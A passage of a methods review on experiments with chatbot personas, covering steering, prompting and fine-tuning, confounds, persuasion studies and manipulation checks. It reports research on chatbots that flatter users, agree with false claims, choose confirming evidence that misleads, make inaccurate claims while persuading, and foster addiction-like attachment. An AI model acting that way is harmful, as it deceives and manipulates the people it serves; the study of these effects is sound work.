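The behavioural result was less clear. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took time but earned no extra pay. Overall, 44% did. The relationship-seeking and avoiding groups did not differ significantly, partly because many people with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye. Among those people, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

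Kirk and colleagues describe a pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which is a feature of some addictions. They found it in 23% of individuals and estimate one extra case for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or about 4 percentage points. But they sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness at parting rose slightly is counted with someone who has a serious problem. The figure is therefore an early warning sign rather than a rate of dependence.

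Relationship-seeking chatbots lifted mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones, but this advantage also shrank with time. After four weeks, they had not detectably improved emotional or social health, as they might have if these attachments met a real need. The difference in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects, good or bad, though a few vulnerable people could still have fared much worse.

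The random assignment supports the conclusion that a warmer chatbot was no better for people than a colder one. The study's abstract also claims that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit, but random assignment does not support that claim, because every arm used a chatbot and Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the four-week trial and the single session. In their non-randomised comparison of the two trials, people who had discussed politics for the month had better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who had discussed personal matters did not.

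### The sycophancy that came with it

On a sycophancy benchmark, the steered model's score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but if the score rose evenly, the warmest and coldest arms would still have differed by about 34 points. A participant who grew attached to the warm chatbot may therefore have been responding to its friendliness, its readiness to agree, or both.

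Sycophancy kept rising with the dose, whereas engagement and attachment peaked at 0.5. Sycophancy therefore can't explain the whole pattern unless people tire of too much of it. It could still explain part of the rise from the coldest chatbot to the moderately warm one. The trial measured the combined effects of everything this vector changes, so attributing them to relationship-seeking assumes that sycophancy contributed little.

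Ibrahim and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for warmth also became more sycophantic, so the side effect does not seem specific to steering. Their result suggests that models learn the two traits together.

Researchers can try to remove other traits from a vector, but the one detailed attempt among these studies had little success. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to steer a small model towards openness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, but found that their vector overlapped with conscientiousness. They kept only the clearest examples of openness and added a second vector that pointed from conscientiousness to openness. Even then, steering raised the openness score by only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a prompt raised it by 0.24.

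### Prompting, fine-tuning or steering?

Handa and colleagues also compared the three methods on all the Big Five traits. The table averages their results over the traits for Gemma-2-2B, the only model on which they tested all three methods. The last column shows the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Average rise in trait score (0 to 1) | Average change in accuracy |
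|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 0.69 | −7 points |
| Fine-tuning | 0.74 | −7 points |
| Steering | 0.39 | −26 points |

Steering did worst on both counts, and steering the model towards agreeableness caused a fall of 45 points, which was larger than the average. If the agreeable arm of an experiment used a model like that, participants would be talking to an adviser that was much less competent as well as more agreeable.

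Yet Kirk and colleagues' steered model lost only a few per cent on most benchmarks. Its size may explain part of the gap, since it was about 35 times larger. The dose probably matters too, because Handa and colleagues searched for the strength that best brought out each trait, while Kirk and colleagues gave coherence equal weight and then avoided the strongest doses. Kirk and colleagues also trained their vector instead of subtracting averages. The Gemma results show how much steering can harm a small model at high doses, but steering need not always do that much harm.

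A newer comparison, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that whether prompting or steering works better also depends on how specific the target behaviour is. It tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored replies from 0 to 4 on a combination of the target behaviour, fluency and following the user's request. For a broad aim, such as expressing autonomy, prompts with examples and simple difference vectors both scored 3.10 on Gemma-2-9B. When the aim was to use a particular expression, such as "self-authored", the prompts scored 3.47, trained vectors 2.12 and simple vectors 0.05. On the other two models, prompts scored higher even for the broad personality aims.

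*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a better result for steering. Its best method intervenes at every layer and varies the strength from one activation to the next. It beat prompting on all three models tested on traits from Anthropic's persona-vector work. On a test of exact instructions, though, the simpler vectors could not reproduce every kind of instruction that a prompt can give. The two studies' main results differ, but in both, steering works best on broad traits and poorly on precise ones.

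In the hypothetical study of quarrels, researchers could use steering to make the adviser warmer, but they would still need a prompt to make it give exactly two reasons in each reply. Steering and prompting are easy to combine. For example, Kirk and colleagues used a system prompt to give their steered chatbot its memories of earlier conversations.

Researchers can also adjust the strength of a persona created by a prompt. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes a method in which the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once under the persona's prompt and once under a default prompt. A multiplier, α, then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores. This needs no vector and no training, but researchers must have access to the scores, which commercial services rarely provide in full.

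For most experiments with two arms and short conversations, a well-piloted prompt is the sensible first choice. Steering is worth the extra work when researchers want to know how much of a trait it takes to affect people, or when participants will have weeks to talk the chatbot out of its role. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial products.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
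|---|---|---|---|
| Control of dose | Rough, through wording | One strength per model or checkpoint | Continuous, but each vector needs its own calibration |
| Stability | Users can override it, and it may fade | Needs no instructions, but still needs testing in long chats | Resisted requests to change style at high doses; no protection at λ = 0 |
| Side effects | Tone, length and amount of argument can change with the trait | Training data can change accuracy and other traits | Related traits change too; clarity and accuracy can fall at high doses |
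| Model access | Almost any model | Open weights or a provider's training service | Open weights |
| Cost | Low: writing and piloting | High: new data and retraining for each revision | High at first: building and calibrating the vector, then hosting the model; new doses are almost free |

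## What else changes when the trait changes?

Random assignment balances the people across the arms, but not the chatbots' text. If a warm adviser also writes longer replies, recruiting more people won't separate the effect of warmth from that of length. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer call a feature like warmth a "latent treatment", because researchers can change it only by changing the text, which may change other features too.

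They illustrate the problem with invented figures for political advertisements. An ad may or may not attack an opponent, and it may or may not focus on policy. The table gives the turnout that each of the four combinations would produce.

| | No policy focus | Policy focus |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 40% | 50% |
| Attack | 35% | 39% |

An attack lowers turnout by 5 points in ads without a policy focus and by 11 points in ads with one. If half of all ads focus on policy, an attack lowers turnout by 8 points on average. Now suppose that a quarter of the attack ads focus on policy, compared with two thirds of the others. Average turnout is then 36% among people who saw an attack and 46.7% among everyone else, a gap of 10.7 points. A quarter of that gap comes from the difference in policy focus, even though people were assigned to ads at random.

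The difference in turnout between the two kinds of ad would equal the effect of attacking only if policy focus were equally common in both, or had no effect on turnout. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments from two leading political science journals and judged that 66% were open to this kind of confounding.

Even when the texts differ only in the trait, readers can infer other differences from it, and these inferences can also confound the results. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support attacking a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Those who read that it was a democracy were less willing to attack, but they were also more likely to think it was rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and allied with the United States.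 Any of these beliefs could have made them less willing.

Dafoe and colleagues call the missing condition information equivalence. If Z is the version a person reads and B stands for their beliefs about everything except the feature under study, the condition is

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0).

People who talk to a warm chatbot may similarly assume it is newer or smarter than a cold one, or that a more careful company built it. Researchers can check for such assumptions with a placebo test, in which they ask participants about something the trait could not have changed. Dafoe and colleagues asked what the country had been like ten years earlier. In a chatbot study, researchers could ask how recent participants think the chatbot's information is. If the answers differ between arms, participants have inferred more than the researchers intended.

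### Features that travel with a trait

Warmth often comes with agreement. A model that tells people they were right tends to say so kindly, and the vector that Kirk and colleagues trained for relationship-seeking also made their model more sycophantic. Formality tends to come with neutrality. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) wanted some chatbots to praise the user and others to stay neutral. They told the neutral ones to avoid praise and emotion, but also to write in a concise, structured and professional style, while the others wrote conversationally. Sun and Wang acknowledge that this may confound neutrality with formality.

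A model may write less fluently when researchers push it far from its usual style. Strong steering can garble the text, and a prompt with too many rules can make it stilted. Readers may take clumsy writing as a sign of poor advice, so people who resist a strongly steered adviser may be reacting to its prose rather than to the trait being tested.

The effect on reply length is harder to predict. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm wrote shorter replies than the originals, even though expressing sympathy should add words. Length matters because longer replies take more time to read and may look more thorough even when they add nothing.

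Longer replies usually contain more information. But giving both arms the same length limit can also make them differ in information. If the limit is 80 words, an adviser that uses 30 of them to express sympathy has 50 left for advice, while a neutral adviser has all 80.

Any trait that involves agreement puts accuracy at risk, because a chatbot that always agrees will sometimes agree with something false. Some studies include false answers in their definition of the trait. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, studied sycophancy in which a model gives an answer it recognises as wrong because the answer fits the user's beliefs. Participants who encountered this behaviour showed trust in the model only 58% of the time and reported trusting it less afterwards. This tells us little about flattery itself, because the wrong answers gave participants good reason to lose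 trust. Accuracy can also fall when the trait doesn't involve agreement, though researchers disagree about how much warmth training causes this.

Finally, fine-tuning and steering can weaken a model's general capability. Participants in one arm then get an adviser that is both friendlier and less capable, which matters because more capable models tend to be more persuasive.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive?

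The best evidence on how these features change together comes from research on political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 positions on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

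Participants had to stay for only two turns but averaged seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by 2.9 points more in conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

To study capability, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training. Models built with ten times the computation were 1.83 points more persuasive, and larger models also made more accurate claims. But a developer's later training could matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size.

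The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each specified a strategy: giving facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, pointing to what other people believe, arguing as politicians do in parliamentary debates, or listening at length before arguing. The last let the model choose among these strategies. The prompt to give facts and evidence moved opinion most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompts to make moral appeals and to listen first did worse than the basic prompt.

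Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models to persuade. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference to persuasion (0.26 points). A reward model, which scores replies, worked better. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far the user's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points for open models and made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. For commercial models, it added only 0.63 points on average. Personalising the arguments added 0.43 points.

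Prompts that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out the claims in about 91,000 conversations. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

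Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its scores correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate with the information prompt and 78% with the other prompts. In the open models, the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while the fine-tuning that did not increase persuasion raised it by 4.9. Hackenburg and colleagues also predicted which conditions would persuade most. In those conditions, opinion moved by 15.9 points and 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% inaccurate.

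The false claims seem more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (−0.73 points, not significant). But this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not reliably more persuasive.

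### Is information a confound or the mechanism?

Whether to hold the other changes constant depends on the research question. A regulator may want to know whether an information prompt makes a chatbot more persuasive. The extra claims that the prompt produces are part of how it works, so removing them would remove much of what the regulator wants to measure. A psychologist may want to know whether stories persuade better than moral appeals. If stories contain fewer facts, the number of facts is a confound that the psychologist needs to hold constant.

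Random assignment of the prompts shows that they caused the differences in both claims and persuasion, but not that the claims caused the persuasion. An information prompt may also make the model sound more expert or organise its arguments better.

The results for the reward model suggest that the number of claims is only part of the story. It added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, this predicts a gain of

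1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points,

but the actual gain was 2.32. Perhaps the reward model picked more relevant claims or better wording, or perhaps a claim was worth more in those conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, which also leaves room for other causes.

A direct test would randomly assign the number of claims. Researchers could tell the same chatbot to make three claims in one arm and ten in another, keeping the strategy and tone the same. The longer list might still look more impressive regardless of its content, so they would also want an arm with ten trivial claims.

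### How much could length explain?

Suppose that in the study of quarrels, a warm adviser leaves people 0.30 points surer that they were right than a neutral adviser does. Its replies average 110 words and the neutral adviser's 70. If every ten extra words add 0.05 points whatever the tone, the extra 40 words account for

4 × 0.05 = 0.20 points,

which leaves only 0.10 for warmth.

This calculation requires knowing the effect of length alone. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning people to a neutral adviser that writes either 70 or 110 words. Adjusting instead for the length of the conversations they already have can create an apparent effect where there is none, although it costs less.

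In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people talk to a neutral adviser and 200 talk to a warm one. Half of each group is talkative and half is reserved. Talkative people rate their certainty at 5 and reserved people at 4, whichever adviser they meet, so the persona has no effect on certainty. With the neutral adviser, talkative people have long conversations and reserved people have short ones. With the warm adviser, half of the reserved people have long conversations too.

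| | Long conversations | Short conversations | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm adviser | 4.67 (150 people) | 4.00 (50 people) | 4.50 |
| Neutral adviser | 5.00 (100 people) | 4.00 (100 people) | 4.50 |
| Difference | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing everyone in the warm arm with everyone in the neutral arm gives the correct answer of zero. Comparing only people whose conversations were equally long makes the warm adviser seem to reduce certainty by about 0.21 points on average, because the long conversations in the warm arm include 50 reserved people whose counterparts in the neutral arm had short ones. A regression that controls for conversation length is biased in the same way.

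Researchers also can't safely adjust for anything the persona influences during the chat, such as the number of facts or how friendly the participant was. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that are consequences of the treatment, even in fixed texts. Researchers can safely adjust for what they set before the conversation began, such as a randomly assigned word limit.

### Holding other features constant

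The simplest remedy is a shared block of instructions, like the one in the study of quarrels. Sun and Wang went further by giving all their chatbots the same material about self-driving cars and telling them to rely on nothing else. Participants still received different information, because they told some chatbots to give both benefits and risks and others to use only the evidence that favoured the user's side.

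If the warm and neutral advisers' replies must be the same length, the words that express warmth displace other content. Researchers can also require a set amount of content, such as two reasons per reply. Or they could let the warm adviser write more and add filler to the neutral adviser's replies to match. But no filler is entirely neutral. For example, if the neutral adviser repeats what the user wrote, people may feel that it is listening, which is part of what warmth conveys.

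Shared instructions don't control what participants infer. Researchers can tell all participants the facts they might otherwise guess, such as which model the chatbot runs on. When Dafoe and colleagues described the imaginary country's trade, alliances and military strength, participants' beliefs about those topics differed less between versions, though some differences remained. Beliefs about its region, wealth and religion still differed greatly.

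A cleverer remedy is to give participants a reason to think that the trait arose by chance. In another version of the experiment, the country was a fragile democracy when an officer shot at its president. In one arm the president survived and the country stayed a democracy, while in the other he died and the army took over. Because luck decided the outcome, participants could infer little from it about what the country had been like before, and their background beliefs differed much less between the arms.

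The equivalent for a chatbot would be to tell participants that a random draw had set its manner, which would give them less reason to infer anything about its quality. But people who know that a lottery made the chatbot friendly may not experience it as friendly, so the remedy could weaken the trait. It may also work only partly. In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues used a lottery for childcare places, and people's beliefs about the employer still differed between arms, possibly because winners assumed there were more places than losers did.

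### Varying features separately

Researchers can also vary a companion feature independently of the trait instead of holding it constant. In the study of quarrels, they could cross tone with length, giving four arms: neutral and short, neutral and long, warm and short, and warm and long. If the means were 4.4, 4.6, 4.5 and 4.7, respectively, length would account for 0.20 of the original 0.30 gap between the warm, long arm and the neutral, short arm, and warmth would account for 0.10.

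Detecting small differences requires many participants. By the rule of thumb of 16/d², a difference of 0.30 requires 400 people in each of two arms, but a difference of 0.10 requires 3,600 people with each tone, or 7,200 in all. To test whether warmth works differently in long replies, researchers would need four times that total to detect a difference of 0.10 between the two effects.

That kind of difference can be the main finding. Sun and Wang varied agreement and praise independently in an experiment where 224 people talked with GPT-4o about self-driving cars. The chatbot either adapted to the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and was either complimentary or neutral. The table shows how people rated the chatbot's authenticity on a scale from 1 to 7.

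| | Presented both sides | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

If the researchers had compared only a complimentary, adapting chatbot with a neutral, balanced one, they would have found a difference of 0.16 points and probably concluded that sycophancy hardly affects perceived authenticity. The full design suggests that agreement lowers perceived authenticity by 0.48 points when the chatbot also praises the user and raises it by 0.38 points when it doesn't. People may accept agreement from a matter-of-fact chatbot but suspect flattery from one that also compliments them.

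The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each mean has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither the fall nor the rise is convincing on its own. Only the difference between them is statistically significant (p = 0.033). The arms also differed less than planned, since people rated the complimentary chatbots only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral ones. Sun and Wang report that perceived authenticity in turn affected trust, but they didn't randomly assign authenticity, so the evidence for this step is only correlational.

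The experiment shows that agreement and praise can have different effects on the same people. Adapting to the user's view lowered "reactance", the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them, from 2.75 to 2.09. Praise had no significant effect on reactance, but it made the chatbot feel more like a social presence (4.10 against 3.56).

Researchers can also isolate one component at a time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* isolates the evidence that a chatbot chooses to show. Batista and Griffiths first argue mathematically that a chatbot can mislead a perfectly rational person without flattery or falsehood, just by choosing examples that fit the person's current guess.

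Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and thinks the hidden rule is equally likely to be "goes up by two" or "any even numbers". Suppose also that the narrow rule allows 10 sequences and the broad rule allows those 10 plus 90 others. If a neutral source picked 8, 10, 12 at random from the sequences the true rule allows, that pick would be ten times as likely under the narrow rule. The person should then be 91% sure of the narrow rule, and 99% sure after another such example. But if the chatbot chose the sequence because the person had guessed "goes up by two", the sequence is no evidence for that guess. A person who treats it as a random draw becomes more certain without getting any closer to the truth.

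Batista and Griffiths tested this with their number puzzle, giving each person three rounds with GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. In each round, people guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

| Arm | Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Fitted the player's guess | 8.4% |
| Disconfirming | Broke the player's guess | 14.1% |
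| Random | Came from a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Default | Left to the model | 5.9% |
| Agreeable | Left to the model, which also praised the player's thinking | 11.8% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming arm and 5.4 in the default arm. It fell by 20.6 in the disconfirming arm and 56.8 in the random arm. The confirming chatbot was not instructed to praise anyone, and its sequences all fit the true rule, so a check for false statements would have found none.

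The results support the theory better for confidence than for discovery. The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could be chance (p = 0.143). Random sequences may have helped more than disconfirming ones because they can rule out several wrong guesses at once. More people dropped out of the random arm, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming arm. But this can't explain the fall in confidence, because the average fall in the random arm would still have been about 48 points even if everyone who left had stayed as confident as before.

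Comparing the agreeable arm with the default one gives some idea of what praise added. More people found the rule with the agreeable chatbot than with the default one, but with about 100 people in each arm, that gap could easily be chance. Both chatbots also chose their own sequences, and the instruction to praise may have changed which ones the model picked. Giving people confirming sequences with and without praise would separate the effect of the praise from the effect of the sequences. A number puzzle also has low stakes, and praise may matter more when people care about being right.

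All these designs require researchers to think of the companion feature in advance. Fong and Grimmer suggest writing many versions of each text so that researchers can adjust for features they notice later. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they wrote 100 versions of a passage about American commitments and combined them with other arguments that varied. The passage raised support by 5.2 points out of 100. They then considered whether the dates in many of the texts might explain the increase. Some texts with the passage mentioned dates, and so did some without it, so they could adjust for dates. The estimate fell only to 4.7.

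Imai and Nakamura (2026) develop a related approach in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In their approach, a language model produces the texts, which helps researchers adjust for the texts' other features. But no adjustment can separate features that always occur together. In a live chat, researchers would also have to use only text that the participant had not influenced, such as the chatbot's opening message.

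### When a companion feature belongs to the persona

Removing every feature that usually accompanies a trait can make a persona implausible. Dafoe and colleagues call this problem the plausibility constraint. The more details researchers fix, the more likely they are to describe something that doesn't exist, such as a Western European democracy whose criminal courts use Sharia law. A warm adviser that isn't allowed to mention the user's feelings and a companion chatbot that replies in numbered lists are similar cases. Participants may find such chatbots odd, which adds another confound.

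Some features that change along with a trait are better understood as part of it. Fong and Grimmer give the example of tone in attack ads. Someone could write an attack in a cheerful tone, but a harsh tone normally follows from attacking, so they treat it as part of what makes an ad negative. By the same reasoning, an adviser's sympathetic words are part of its warmth, but any extra advice it gives is not, because a cold adviser could give the same advice.

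Which features to keep also depends on what the experiment is meant to inform. If a company makes its chatbot warmer and the replies grow by 40 words, users get both changes and the full 0.30-point effect. Researchers testing a theory about warmth need the 0.10-point effect of warmth alone. Those who cross tone with length can report both figures. Those who run only two arms should describe the treatment as "warmer and longer replies".

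Sun and Wang defend their formal neutral chatbot on these grounds, arguing that products which avoid praise usually sound professional as well. That is reasonable for an experiment about existing products, but it means they measured the effect of friendly praise compared with professional reserve, not of praise alone. They also told their complimentary, balanced chatbot to use phrases such as "You're absolutely right!" and then present both sides. Participants found this chatbot more authentic than the one that praised them and agreed, even though the combination looks unnatural on paper. Researchers may therefore be poor judges of what will seem unnatural, and can ask people in a pilot before they give up on separating two features.

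## How can researchers check that participants met the intended persona?

Researchers who assign a participant to an agreeing adviser know which prompt the model received, but they don't yet know whether the adviser agreed with the participant or whether the participant noticed. A manipulation check measures whether the arms differed as intended, and psychologists often go without one. Chester and Lasko (2021), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations from one year of a leading journal. About two fifths relied on face validity alone, meaning the only evidence for them was that they looked as if they would work. When researchers did run a check, they usually asked participants a single question.

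The persona researchers assign, the one the chatbot delivers, and the one participants perceive can all differ, so one question is not enough to check them all. Researchers can test for these differences by sending the chatbot fixed messages before the study, coding the actual transcripts, and asking participants to rate the persona.

### Tests on fixed messages

Researchers can first send identical messages to every version of the chatbot and compare the replies. They do this before anyone takes part, so participants can't cause any differences. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by social and computer scientists, treats a single reply as one random draw and asks researchers to report the number of draws and the whole distribution of replies. For example, an adviser that agrees in 19 of 20 replies to the same message is a different treatment from one that agrees in 12 of 20.

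In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four GPT-5.4-mini personas on published benchmarks before any participant interacted with them. The researchers prompted the "objective" persona to put accuracy above agreement, a second to show soft sycophancy, and a third to show hard sycophancy. The baseline had no persona prompt.

| Share of replies that | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
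|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Cleared both sides of the same conflict | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Were correct after repeated pressure | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Were correct on general knowledge, without pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

If Naveed and Fain had measured only validation, they would have concluded that the harder prompt added nothing. The last row tests general knowledge, which the persona should not have changed. *Making inferential leaps*, a 2022 paper on causal inference in social psychology, recommends more attention to whether a manipulation changes only what it is meant to change. The result in the last row makes it unlikely that participants were reacting to a difference in general knowledge. They may still have been reacting to a difference in tone, which Naveed and Fain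 acknowledge their prompts did not control.

Fixed tests predict how a persona will behave in a study only if the test messages resemble what participants will write. After the benchmarks, 200 people each discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. They rated the objective persona as less respectful than the hard-sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5). But their ratings of the hard-sycophantic persona and the baseline did not differ significantly, although the two were 51 points apart on the benchmark in which a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers to factual questions. The participants discussed matters of opinion and had only about three and a half exchanges per topic, which may have given the hard-sycophantic persona few chances to give in. Messages from a pilot would therefore make better test material than a benchmark written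 for another purpose.

### Coding the conversations

The transcripts record what participants read. *AI Behavioral Science* advises researchers to set criteria in advance for whether the protocol was followed, audit the transcripts against them, and report deviations. In the invented study of quarrels, the criteria could come from each adviser's prompt, such as giving two reasons in every reply. Researchers who write their criteria after reading the transcripts can unintentionally choose the ones on which the arms differ most.

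Few teams can read thousands of conversations, so many use an LLM judge, a language model that labels the text. Researchers first need to write a codebook that defines each label. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that researchers have used "sycophancy" for agreeing with false claims, endorsing conduct in a personal conflict, supporting political views and failing to question how a user frames a problem. A judge told only to rate sycophancy could apply any of these definitions. Researchers should choose one and specify how to label borderline cases. For example, they could count "I can see why that hurt" as sympathy, not agreement.

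The judge should also not know which arm each conversation came from. Researchers can remove the system prompt and condition labels and shuffle the conversations. Naveed and Fain did something similar in a second study, on email writing, where the grader knew neither the persona nor whether a draft came before or after the AI's feedback. The judge can't be fully blind, though, because the text often reveals the arm.

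Next, people need to code a sample without seeing the judge's labels. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label whether each chatbot reply considered the other person's perspective. Two experts then coded 100 replies, half of which the judge had labelled "yes" and half "no". They agreed with each other on 85% of the replies, and with the judge on 85% and 94%. Because coders can agree by luck, researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa,

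κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In this sample pₑ was about 0.5, so κ was 0.35/0.5, or 0.70. If both coders had answered "no" for 90% of the replies, chance agreement would have been 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same 85% would have given a κ of only 0.17.

A balanced sample has a drawback of its own. Suppose that people overturn 5 of the judge's 50 "yes" labels and 5 of its 50 "no" labels, which is 90% agreement. If the judge says "yes" for just 10% of all replies, the true rate is about

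0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18,

nearly twice what the judge reports. Researchers have to weight the sample back to the real proportions before they use it to correct a rate.

Errors that differ by arm are the most harmful because they can create a difference where there is none. Suppose 40% of replies agree with the user in both a warm arm and a neutral arm. The judge labels all of these correctly, but it also mislabels warmth as agreement in 20% of the remaining warm replies and 5% of the remaining neutral ones. The measured rates are then 52% in the warm arm and 43% in the neutral arm. Researchers would miss this if they only calculated how often the judge matched human raters across the whole study, so the human-rated sample has to be large enough to estimate the judge's error rates separately in each arm.

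### What readers and participants notice

For the third check, researchers need a good set of questions. Rehani and colleagues developed one for sycophancy in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, using three samples totaling 877 people. Participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot. The first study began with 30 statements based on earlier research and dictionary definitions. The second produced a scale of eight statements in three groups, and the third confirmed this structure on new conversations. The table gives results from the second study, which prompted half of the chatbots to show high sycophancy and half to show low sycophancy.

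| Component | What the chatbot did | High against low (d) | Correlation with empathy | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's view; did not disagree; did not question assumptions | 2.17 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Obsequiousness | Flattered excessively; seemed eager to please; sought the user's good graces | 1.85 | 0.09 | −0.26 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic; seemed excited to engage | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
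| Whole scale | | 2.32 | 0.32 | −0.08 |

In the third study, the overall difference was smaller but still very large (d = 1.57), and the correlation with empathy was 0.24. The components are worth reporting separately because people trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious and more when they seemed excited, and the total score averages out these opposite patterns.

A d of 2.32 shows that readers could tell the two kinds of chatbot apart, but not that sycophancy was the only difference. The figure would be just as large if the sycophantic chatbots had also been warmer, wordier or less accurate, and the link with empathy gives a reason to suspect warmth in particular. To find out, researchers have to ask about traits that should have stayed the same. Chester and Lasko likewise recommend estimating a manipulation's effect on several related constructs. In the study of quarrels, participants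 could rate the adviser's warmth, competence and effort as well as its agreement.

Rehani and colleagues also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. The models' ratings separated the high and low chatbots with d between 4.47 and 5.09, about twice the human figure. Part of the increase arises because d divides the difference in mean ratings by their spread, and one model rates more uniformly than hundreds of different people. The raw gaps on the 5-point scale are easier to compare. The overall gap was 1.39 points for people in the second study and 2.04 to 2.39 for the models. On excitement, it was 0.42 for people and 1.85 to 2.21 for the models.

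The judges ranked the chatbots in the right order but greatly exaggerated the difference in enthusiasm. A conversation full of agreement may have raised their scores on every item. The people rated a smaller set of conversations, so the comparison is not exact, but that is unlikely to explain a gap four or five times as wide. A team that relied on such a judge could report a huge difference in enthusiasm between its arms that readers would barely notice. It would also struggle to reuse these judges, because the model versions that Rehani and colleagues name in their methods differ from those in their discussion.

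All the human raters were outside observers. Flattery is probably harder to recognise when it is aimed at you, which would help explain why some participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called a sycophantic chatbot "objective". Using GPT-4o to classify participants' written reflections, the researchers found such descriptions in 7% of reflections on the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of reflections on the disapproving one, which is not a significant difference. The measure is crude because it misses participants who thought the AI was objective but didn't write that.

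When checks disagree, the interpretation depends on where they disagree. If participants rate a sycophantic AI as objective but the transcripts are full of agreement, the manipulation still worked. Sycophancy may persuade partly because people mistake agreement for objectivity.

| Fixed tests | Transcripts | Participants' ratings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms differ | Arms alike | Arms alike | Participants' messages, or the length of the chat, weakened the trait |
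| Arms differ | Arms differ | Arms alike | People received the trait without recognising it, or the question was poor |
| Arms alike | Arms alike | Arms differ | People reacted to something the coding missed, such as reply speed, or inferred the trait from their own answers |

The second row is a failure only if the theory requires people to notice the trait. For example, researchers testing whether people resist obvious flattery need participants who noticed the flattery. If the trait is reply length, researchers don't need to ask participants about it because they can count the words.

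### When to ask participants

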